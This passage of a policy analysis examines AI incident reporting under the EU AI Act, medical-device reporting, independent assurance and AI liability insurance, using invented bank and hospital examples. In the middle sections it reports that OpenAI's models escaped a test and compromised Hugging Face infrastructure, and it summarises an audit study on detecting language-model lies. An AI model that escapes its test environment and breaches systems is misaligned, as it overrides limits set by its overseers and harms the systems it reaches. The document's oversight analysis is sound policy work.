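The later dates therefore matter to a bank or hospital, not the earlier ones. This is an interpretation, but other parts of the amending regulation fit it. For example, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. That deadline would be odd if providers already had to have those plans.

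Many tools may remain exempt from the reporting duty even after 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union, a provider may also keep selling new units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The invented provider could therefore put its credit tool on sale in November 2027 and supply it to new banks in 2029 without having to report serious incidents under Article 73. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. How many tools stay exempt will depend on whether retraining a tool, or replacing the language model inside it, counts as a significant change.

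The guidance is not final either. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, the Commission planned to develop guidance on serious incidents during 2026. Latvijas Banka still lists the document as a draft on a page that takes account of the July changes, and no final version appears to have followed, so the question of the single refused loan is still open.

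### What medical-device reports catch

Medical-device law has required incident reports for decades, so its record gives some idea of what the AI Act's reporting duty might achieve. It also matters directly to hospitals because, when an AI tool is a medical device, the device rules govern reports of deaths and injuries, and Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and five working days if the public needs urgent protection. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Hospitals had no such duty when the Therac-25 was in use. Congress gave them one in 1990, and they now have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer,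 and a serious injury to the manufacturer.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had 15 days to report most serious incidents to the MHRA, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Clinicians and patients can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. As in the United States, the rules cover some events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it would exclude a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught.

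The American reports have so far revealed little about errors in AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. In 108 of them, about a quarter, the AI might have contributed to the problem. Another 148, about a third, had too little information to tell. So even the reports that reached the regulator were often no help in looking for patterns in the AI's mistakes.

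*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports on devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports. The other products may have been safe, or hospitals may not have recognised and reported the products' errors. The paper argues that the FDA's system works well for devices that break, but much less well for drift or for tools that perform poorly on patients unlike those in their training data.

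The Therac-25's overdoses burned people, so staff could see that something was wrong, but a patient whose sepsis an AI tool missed looks like any other patient with sepsis. Nobody will report the miss unless someone compares the tool's prediction with what happened, and a legal duty to report can't by itself make a hospital do that. The British system has the same weakness, because a clinician can't send a Yellow Card about an error that nobody has noticed. An authority also can't work out an error rate from reports alone, since it rarely knows how often institutions use each tool.

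### CSET's proposal for three kinds of reporting

A reporting system that relies only on manufacturers and hospitals will miss incidents they overlook or prefer not to report. In 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University, recommended that governments combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Its paper, Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draws on reporting systems in other fields, including health care and transport.

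Suppose the invented hospital group's letter tool leaves out a "not". If a patient is seriously harmed by the wrong treatment as a result, the law would oblige an organisation to report it. If a clinician catches the mistake before signing, the hospital could report it voluntarily, and the authority might learn of the fault before it hurts anyone. If the letter goes out and the patient is the first to notice the mistake, the patient could report it directly, without having to persuade the hospital to.

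The AI Act has parts of this system. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. But a patient who gets a wrong letter may not know whether anyone broke the law, or even that an AI tool wrote it. The Act also has no channel for near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Act never uses the term.

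Dixon and Frase argue mainly from experience in other industries, not from a trial with AI tools. More reporting channels would also bring in more duplicate reports and mistaken complaints. Someone at the authority would have to notice that a patient's complaint, a clinician's note and a provider's report were about the same update, which is harder if only the provider knows the version number.

### Burden, duplicate duties and fear of liability

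The European Union has conceded that the AI Act's burden on companies was "heavier than expected", but it blamed late standards and assessment arrangements more than the reporting duty. The burden of reporting depends on the threshold. If every material error had to be reported, the invented hospital group alone would send 2,400 reports a year, and the authority would have trouble finding the few that mattered. The AI Act avoids this by requiring reports only of serious incidents and accepting incomplete first reports. But as the case of the 30 banks shows, a high threshold can exclude minor incidents that together form a pattern.

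Device regulators have found a way to keep some of those signals with less paperwork. For many types of device, the FDA lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in a quarterly summary instead of reporting each one. The credit tool's provider could similarly send the authority a quarterly count of applications and refusals by district. Banks would not have to decide whether six refused loans were large-scale. The Commission's draft does not include this option, and the provider could compile the counts only if the banks gave it their data.

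Companies also complain of having to report the same event several times. Banks in the EU already report major computer failures, including those caused by cyberattacks, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and leaks of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. If another EU law imposes an equivalent duty on providers of Annex III systems, Article 73 of the AI Act avoids the overlap by requiring them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

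The consultancy RSM calls this "only partial relief", because companies without such an established reporting channel must still report under both sets of rules. The European Commission accepts that makers of lifts and toys, for example, may have to report the same incident twice, and has promised to explain later how the duties fit together. Machinery was on the same list until the July amendments moved it to a separate regime.

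Dropping the overlap can also make it harder to trace incidents to a common cause. Suppose a faulty update takes the credit tool offline for a day and, once it is running again, makes it reject applicants from certain districts. The financial regulator would hear about the outage and the market surveillance authority about the discrimination. Unless they shared this information, they might not trace both problems to the update.

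Fear of liability is harder to remove by redesigning the forms. Hennis argues that providers have strong commercial reasons to read the threshold narrowly, because a report looks like a confession. Providers of the largest general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that one of these providers, OpenAI, told the AI Office in 2026 that its models had escaped a test and compromised part of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. The EU has tried to make reports about these models look less like confessions. Signatories to the code of practice for such models recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission takes the same position in connection with its reporting template for these models, according to the law firm network act legal in *Serious incident reporting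 under the EU AI Act*.

Under American device law, a manufacturer or hospital that files a report does not thereby admit that the device caused the harm. The draft guidance for high-risk systems gives no such assurance, although the Commission could easily add one. This assurance should make it easier to report an uncertain case early, but a claimant who obtains the report could still use the facts in it against the company.

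Deployers have their own reasons not to report incidents. A bank that reports its credit tool for discrimination is also reporting its own lending decisions, and rejected applicants may sue the bank instead of the provider. The bank could dismiss two bad months in two districts as a coincidence. If the provider were equally reluctant to investigate, the authority might not learn of the problem until a rejected applicant complained or someone outside both companies checked the figures.

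## The view that independent assessors should do the checking

The provider and the bank in the credit-scoring example can judge the tool too favourably without being dishonest. Someone must decide which errors are material, which cases to sample and when a bad month is a coincidence, and people with a stake in the answer tend to settle doubtful points in their own favour. A patient, buyer or regulator who sees only the conclusion can't tell how they made those decisions.

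Supporters of independent assessment want outside checks, like the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model, to be routine, so that they don't depend on a university choosing to run them.

### Four different things called assurance

A hospital that calls its letter tool "independently assured" could mean any of four things, and they support very different conclusions.

| Kind of check | What someone examines | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
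|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a management system | The organisation's policies, risk assessments and reviews | The organisation has a process for finding and treating AI risks | Whether any particular tool is accurate |
| Test of a product | One version of a tool, on chosen cases | How often that version was wrong on those cases | How it performs elsewhere, or after an update |
| Internal validation | A model and its use, checked by staff who did not build it | Qualified colleagues challenged the model and accepted it | Whether outsiders can rely on their judgement |
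| Accreditation or certification of an institution | Governance, monitoring and training across the institution | The institution has the structures to use AI tools responsibly | Whether the tools work, and how much checking staff really do |

The main standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, put controls in place, check the results and correct what is wrong. According to ISO (2023), it does this "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate can help a company show that it took due care if someone sues it for negligence, but it does not establish that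 any of the company's systems is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that a certificate does not create a presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act, because only harmonised European standards do that.

The certificate may also cover less than a reader would assume. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that an organisation can certify a single department, and that a new organisation may get a certificate before it is fully operating. The invented hospital group could certify only its IT department and truthfully advertise the certificate, even if no auditor had visited the clinics that sign the letters.

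Comparing a hospital with the standard can still be useful. Ranjbar and Ravn (2024), in *Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals*, did this for a large acute hospital and found problems that would make any tool harder to monitor. Diagnosis codes, a common source of ground truth, are often late or wrong, and separate IT systems make it hard to combine data.

A product test comes closer to what a patient wants to know. BSI, the British standards body, offers a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue of questions, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, that takes an assessor through a single AI application step by step. If an outside assessor repeated the invented group's trial on 1,000 drafts and also found ten material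 errors, that version's true error rate on similar consultations would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Internal validation is most developed in banking. In April 2026 US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". Experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A bank lacks effective challenge if, for example, its lending department can ignore an analyst's finding that a credit model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

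Validation under the guidance has three components, which a bank could apply to the invented credit tool as follows:

- To assess **conceptual soundness**, validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They would ask why the model uses postcodes and how much accuracy it would lose without them.
- In **outcomes analysis**, they compare the model's output with what happened. If the tool gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 5% should have defaulted. This works only for people who received a loan, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
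- In **ongoing monitoring**, they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

The same principles apply when a bank buys a model, even if the provider keeps the code and training data secret. The bank can validate the model itself or hire someone to do it, and it should keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes.

The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face criticism from supervisors just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters. According to KPMG (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information on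 both kinds of excluded AI models.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is reasonable for a bank managing its own risk, since its staff know the business and can see all the data. It helps a rejected applicant less, because they can't read the validation report and have to trust that somebody at the bank was willing to give unwelcome advice.

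### The Joint Commission's certification of hospitals

For American hospitals, the outside assessor is likely to be the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits health care organisations. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

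Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor tools locally, and decide how often based on how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. They should agree with the provider on who does the monitoring, and arrange to be told about updates that call for an extra check. They should also report safety events anonymously to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. This reporting is voluntary, and the two organisations present it as a way to learn from errors without new regulation.

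A voluntary certification programme followed in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is open to organisations the Joint Commission does not accredit. The programme does not certify individual AI tools.

The Joint Commission deliberately left much of the detail to hospitals. In an interview with Healthcare Dive, its executives Ken Grubbs and William Walders said that a hospital should keep a registry of its AI products and track changes to them, but can choose its own form of governance. The hospital also decides which tools to include. When asked whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needed oversight, Walders replied, "It's up to you." An early draft was more prescriptive about who should sit on the governing body, but the Joint Commission changed this after considering small hospitals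 where one person does several jobs.

This flexibility makes the certificate affordable for a rural clinic, but harder to interpret. One certified hospital might check 800 letters a month against the recordings while another relies mainly on clinicians' complaints, and a patient could not tell from the certificate which hospital did which. In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn the certificate. Its announcement (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026) lists the areas that the Joint Commission reviewed, such as monitoring and staff training, but gives no error rate for any tool.

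### An assurance case for the letter tool

A patient would want to know how likely it is that a letter is wrong. An assurance case, a method from safety engineering, is a way to answer such a question openly. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The invented hospital group might make this one:

- **Claim:** Of the 20,000 letters a month, fewer than 100 reach a patient with a material error.
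- **Evidence about the drafts:** In a random sample of 800 drafts, eight had a material error, or 1%.
- **Evidence about the clinicians:** The safety officer planted one error in each of 100 other drafts and made sure that none of these letters went out. Clinicians corrected 80 of the errors.
- **Argument:** An error reaches a patient only if the tool makes it and the clinician misses it. The tool produces about 200 bad drafts a month and clinicians miss a fifth of them, so about 40 bad letters go out. Even if the sample was lucky and the true error rate is 2%, the number would be 80.

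An outside assessor then asks what kinds of error were involved. Of the planted errors, 80 were wrong doses and 20 were missing words, such as a "not". Clinicians caught 76 of the wrong doses but only four of the missing words, because a sentence without its "not" still reads smoothly. The assessor also finds that six of the eight errors the tool itself made were missing words.

This defeats the case. If the tool usually makes this mix of errors, about 150 of the 200 bad drafts each month have a missing word. Clinicians overlook 120 of those, and two or three of the 50 with wrong doses. More than 120 bad letters would then go out each month, which is three times the group's estimate and above the limit in its claim. The original figures are all still correct, but the argument wrongly assumed that clinicians catch the tool's own errors as often as planted ones.

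Eight errors are too few to establish precisely the mix of errors the tool makes, and the claim would still hold if fewer than about 60% of the tool's errors were missing words. But the group can't rely on the claim again until it repeats the test with errors copied from the tool's real mistakes. An auditor of the group's management system might have been satisfied after confirming that the group samples drafts and tests clinicians.

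### The British plan for an assurance profession

An assurance case is useful only if someone competent tries to refute it, and buyers have trouble judging who is competent. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) valued the British AI assurance market at just over £1 billion in 2024 but described the quality of services as unclear. No organisation that certified skills in AI assurance was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

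The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so an official mark for one method of bias audit, for example, could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government says certifying a cybersecurity product under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average. Its plan does not include certifying AI products, so a British hospital might eventually know that its assessor is qualified but have no official verdict on the tool.

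In the roadmap, the government promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need, and work out what information their clients should give them. A professional register or certificate would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

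By June 2026 the consortium had divided up the work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on creating the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute lead on measurement and innovation. techUK, a trade association, heads the industry advisory group. This is progress in organisation, but there is little evidence yet on whether assessors have become better.

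Accreditation for management-system auditors has moved faster. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, including rules on competence, conflicts of interest and the length of audits. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes BSI as the first such body that UKAS has accredited. A hospital with a BSI certificate therefore has an auditor that UKAS has checked, but that auditor examines the hospital's procedures, and only the hospital itself examines the letters.

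### Snapshots, access and payment

Critics object that an assessor sees a tool, or an organisation, only at one moment. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Chauvin and colleagues found that model endpoints changed a little less than once a year on average, so the model behind a tool could change two or three times before its user's certificate expired. If an update doubled the error rate of the invented letter tool halfway between two annual audits, the group would draft 120,000 letters before the next audit, with 1,200 extra material errors. The auditor might not notice the increase even then, because the audit covers procedures.

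*SECure* (2020), a proposal for certifying AI systems, suggested very short-lived certificates, renewed through largely automated checks. It also recommended that each certificate state what it covers, since companies display the mark widely while the scope is hard to find. A product's certificate could also lapse whenever the provider changes the model, until someone repeats the test. This would work only if the provider announced its changes. An assessor's annual visit can't replace the hospital's own monthly sample, but the assessor can check that somebody takes the sample and acts on it.

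Lack of access is a more serious problem for some kinds of assessment than for others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The auditors had three different tasks:

- They estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view inside the model.
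- They judged whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or had substituted its answer to a different input. Here access to the model's inner layers was decisive.
- They detected lies told by four large language models. A first look at the models' internal activity was crucial, but deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial tools. Still, the results suggest that an assessor could measure the letter tool's error rate without seeing inside the model. The assessor would need recordings, drafts and signed letters, all of which the hospital has. Access to the model would matter more if the assessor suspected that the provider had supplied a version specially prepared for the test.

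Outside assessors may get little access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A hospital or bank can reduce this problem by writing audit rights into the contract before it buys a tool, when it has the most bargaining power.

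Payment is harder to fix. An assessor paid by the company it assesses may lose its fees after an unfavourable report. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading this kind of independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2. Most third-party audits of algorithms today would get 2. An audit gets 3 only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

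*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards that are standard in finance: public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, limits on selling the client other services, and disclosure of financial ties. These make a conflict easier to see, but the client still pays the auditor. For the invented letter tool, the 40 hospitals that use it could jointly appoint one assessor and share the cost, so that no single hospital or provider could dismiss the assessor for reporting problems.

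Assessors who use AI to do the checking face a further problem, because an auditing model can have the same blind spots as the model it audits. Suppose the letter tool's provider and an outside assessor each use a language model to look for bad drafts, and each model misses a share *p* of them. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both models miss the same bad draft with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

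If *p* is 20% and there is no correlation, 4% of bad drafts get past both models, or eight of the invented group's 200. The number rises to 24 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 40 with perfect correlation, when the second model adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that at a correlation of 0.5, any number of checkers of the same kind is worth at most two independent opinions. They cite a study in which nine language models from seven model families, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. An assessor would probably gain more by paying a clinician to compare some letters with the recordings than by adding another model.

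No one yet knows whether certified users have fewer incidents. Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes evidence about its adoption as thin. The Joint Commission's certificate is only a few months old. Experience with other technology gives some reason for caution, as *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) found security-certified industrial control products with flaws that the certification standards should have caught.

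A simple comparison of incident counts would not settle the matter for AI tools either. Well-run hospitals are likely to apply for certificates first, so certified hospitals might have fewer incidents anyway. But a certified hospital that starts checking its letters will find errors it used to miss, and may look worse than a hospital that never checks. In a fair study, someone would count errors the same way at both kinds of hospital, before and after certification. Insurers have a financial reason to want the answer, and some already consider assurance practices when they decide on cover, according to techUK.

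## The view that insurance should reward safer use

An assessor usually earns the same fee whether or not the tool it approved later hurts someone. An insurer has to pay for the harm, so it has reason to demand good controls, charge more where they are poor, and learn from every claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for AI agents, systems that act with little or no human oversight. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, led the work, and the co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

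The argument has a good precedent in anaesthesia. In the 1980s, malpractice premiums for Harvard Medical School's anaesthesia department rose rapidly. According to *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology*, an investigation found that continuous monitoring could prevent most of the problems, and the resulting guidelines spread to many countries. Researchers in the Closed Claims Project also used insurers' malpractice files to develop safety measures. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a review in which deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000 after such measures. The review gave no test of statistical significance, and better drugs and training may explain part of the fall. It also helped that deaths under anaesthetic are easier to notice than most errors in a letter.

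### How an insurer sets a premium

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should offer cover and at what price. The underwriter starts with the expected loss, which is the number of claims expected in a year (the frequency) multiplied by their average cost (the severity).

Suppose the invented hospital group sends out 1,500 letters a year with a material error, close to the outside assessor's estimate. One in 500 of these leads to a successful claim, and the average claim costs $100,000. The expected loss is

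1,500 × 1/500 × $100,000 = $300,000 a year.

The premium also has to cover the insurer's running costs, its profit and the capital it holds for bad years. If the insurer aims to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, it charges $500,000. Suppose the group spends $100,000 a year on software that flags missing words, and this halves the number of bad letters. The premium should fall by $250,000, so the group saves money by making its letters safer.

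The calculation includes only the three letters that lead to a claim. The other 1,497 cost the insurer nothing, even if some hurt patients. Trout and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they write that insurers have no interest in diffuse social harms that nobody can sue over.

The underwriter also needs data to estimate these numbers. If the group had three claims last year, its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 a year, and the right premium anywhere from about $100,000 to $1.5 million. Many years of claims would narrow the range if the risk were stable, but the provider may replace the model several times in those years. Trout and colleagues expect data on AI agents to lose their value within months. Some insurers have no relevant claims. The cyber insurer Resilience could not attribute any of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific attacks,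 according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026).

The size of claims is just as uncertain. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares several losses from false or unlawful AI content. They range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of such different events is of little use in predicting the cost of the next claim.

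Even with better data, an insurer could face large losses if many of its customers rely on one model. Suppose it covers 40 hospital groups like the one in the invented example, all using the same letter tool. It collects $20 million a year in premiums and expects 120 claims, costing $12 million. If the claims are independent, chance variation largely cancels out, and the number will usually be between 100 and 140. But if an update triples the number of harmful errors at every group and nobody notices for a year, the insurer faces 360 claims, costing $36 million. Insuring more users of the same tool would increase the loss.

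Hospitals with different letter tools may have the same problem, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

### The new exclusions

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers often paid for AI-related losses because nothing in the policy ruled them out. The industry calls this "silent" cover. In January 2026 three optional exclusions became available for general liability policies in the United States, which cover businesses when they injure other people or damage their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the standards body of the same name, wrote them. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General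 Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes what each one removes:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the separate policy section on a company's products and finished work.

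All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The invented letter tool clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a sepsis score is a "response". If a wrong letter injured a patient, the hospital group would normally claim on its malpractice cover, which these forms do not change. CG 35 08 would be a bigger concern for the tool's provider.

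Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* reproduces the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes systems that make predictions or recommendations. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover just because a claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

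It is hard to tell how many institutions have lost cover. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports the most detailed count, which comes from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. One insurer can account for many of these records because it files separately in each state. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions.

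Figures on approval differ. CSIS cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The data company Insuraviews examined filings from the first months of 2026 and found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. Many of the rest may still have been pending.

Even an approved exclusion may never appear in a customer's policy. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls these exclusions a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG has filed one but says it has no current plans to use it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters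 might refuse to insure a business at all.

An institution can also lose cover without an obvious exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions or questions on the application form, and that a claim may then be covered by none of several policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far exclusions reach, such as whether an injury arose out of AI if the letter tool accurately copied a doctor's wrong dose. The law firm Jones Day argues that courts should read exclusions narrowly and in favour of the policyholder, but no leading case had settled what the AI exclusions mean by July 2026.

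### Policies that cover AI errors

A small market is moving the other way. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered performance-based cover. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the tool does worse. If the limit were 2%, the invented hospital group might receive a payment once the error rate in its drafts rose above that, without waiting for a patient to sue. The group would gain money by finding more errors, so the insurer would want someone else to check the sample.

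Other policies pay when an AI error leads to a legal claim. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for inaccurate output and underperformance, and AIUC up to $50 million. In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition announced cover for technology businesses whose AI output causes a loss to a customer. According to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), the policy would apply if a customer sued because an AI product had got worse over time.

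A hospital has to check whether such a policy covers users or developers of AI. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use another company's service, so the invented hospital group probably could not use it. Testudo planned its policy for organisations that use other companies' AI systems, and included bodily injury from relying on AI output. Hospitals may need such cover because AI providers often limit their own liability. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

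### What insurers ask, and what a claim needs

An insurer can reward safer use only if it can see how a customer uses AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about a system's safeguards, the organisation's AI governance, how well its staff understand AI and which standards an auditor has checked it against. The insurer should then carry out or require realistic performance tests and simulated attacks, and repeat them during the policy, since an annual questionnaire soon goes out of date. An underwriter who followed this advice would want to see the invented group's monthly samples of 800 drafts and what the safety officer did the last time a sample contained 13 errors.

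Some insurers already do part of this. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. AIUC requires certification against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter. But Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". This makes the policy easier to buy, but it also makes it harder for the insurer to tell which hospitals are careful. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, the organisers concluded that underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI.

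Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Their proposed incident record includes the model and product version, the dates, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the causes, and evidence such as logs and transcripts. For a faulty letter, the hospital group would need at least the recording, the draft, the signed letter, the version of the tool, and evidence of what the patient's injury cost.

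The version matters because the same authors advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the underlying model's supplier. That exclusion would spare the insurer of the 40 hospital groups the losses from the bad update, but leave the groups to cover them. The authors point out that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without logs that trace an error to its source.

### The CSIS proposal for a federal database

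CSIS argues that pricing depends on data that no single insurer can collect. It therefore proposes an incident database at NIST, the US standards institute, with two tracks:

- **Voluntary reports** would cover routine incidents. NIST would remove identifying details, and companies that reported would get confidentiality and some legal protection. The model is NASA's aviation reporting scheme, which attracts tens of thousands of reports a year by offering similar protection.
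- **Mandatory reports** would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Congress would probably have to pass a law that set the threshold and deadline and kept the reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

As the database collected incidents by sector and use, actuaries could begin to estimate how often AI tools cause losses and how large they are. CSIS wants the database built first because its other proposals, including a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, also need the data. The nonprofit Fathom paid for the CSIS paper, which also recommends the system of licensed private verifiers that Fathom devised. But the case for the database has wider support. Trout and colleagues propose a similar one, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two prominent critics of relying on insurers, want regulators to require incident reporting.

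The voluntary track would show what kinds of failure occur better than how often they occur, because reports alone don't give an error rate. A rise in reports might mean only that hospitals had come to trust the scheme. The mandatory track would reduce this problem for severe harm, but the underwriter would still need data on how much institutions use the tools. Trout and colleagues suggest getting this data from the companies that supply the models. NIST would also have to keep the tool's version in each anonymous report so that others could trace a shared fault.

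### Withdrawal, carelessness and hidden incidents

The exclusions give some support to the fear that insurers will leave instead of improving practice. A hospital without cover still has to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But it gets no advice from an insurer, and a small hospital may be unable to compensate a badly injured patient. Sharkey and Abraham are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, where they expect AI cover to grow from a small business into a large one, as cyber insurance did.

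That growth took about 20 years, and insurance still pays for at most a tenth of all cyber losses, according to estimates that Trout and colleagues cite. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for building contractors from insurers licensed in the ordinary state market.

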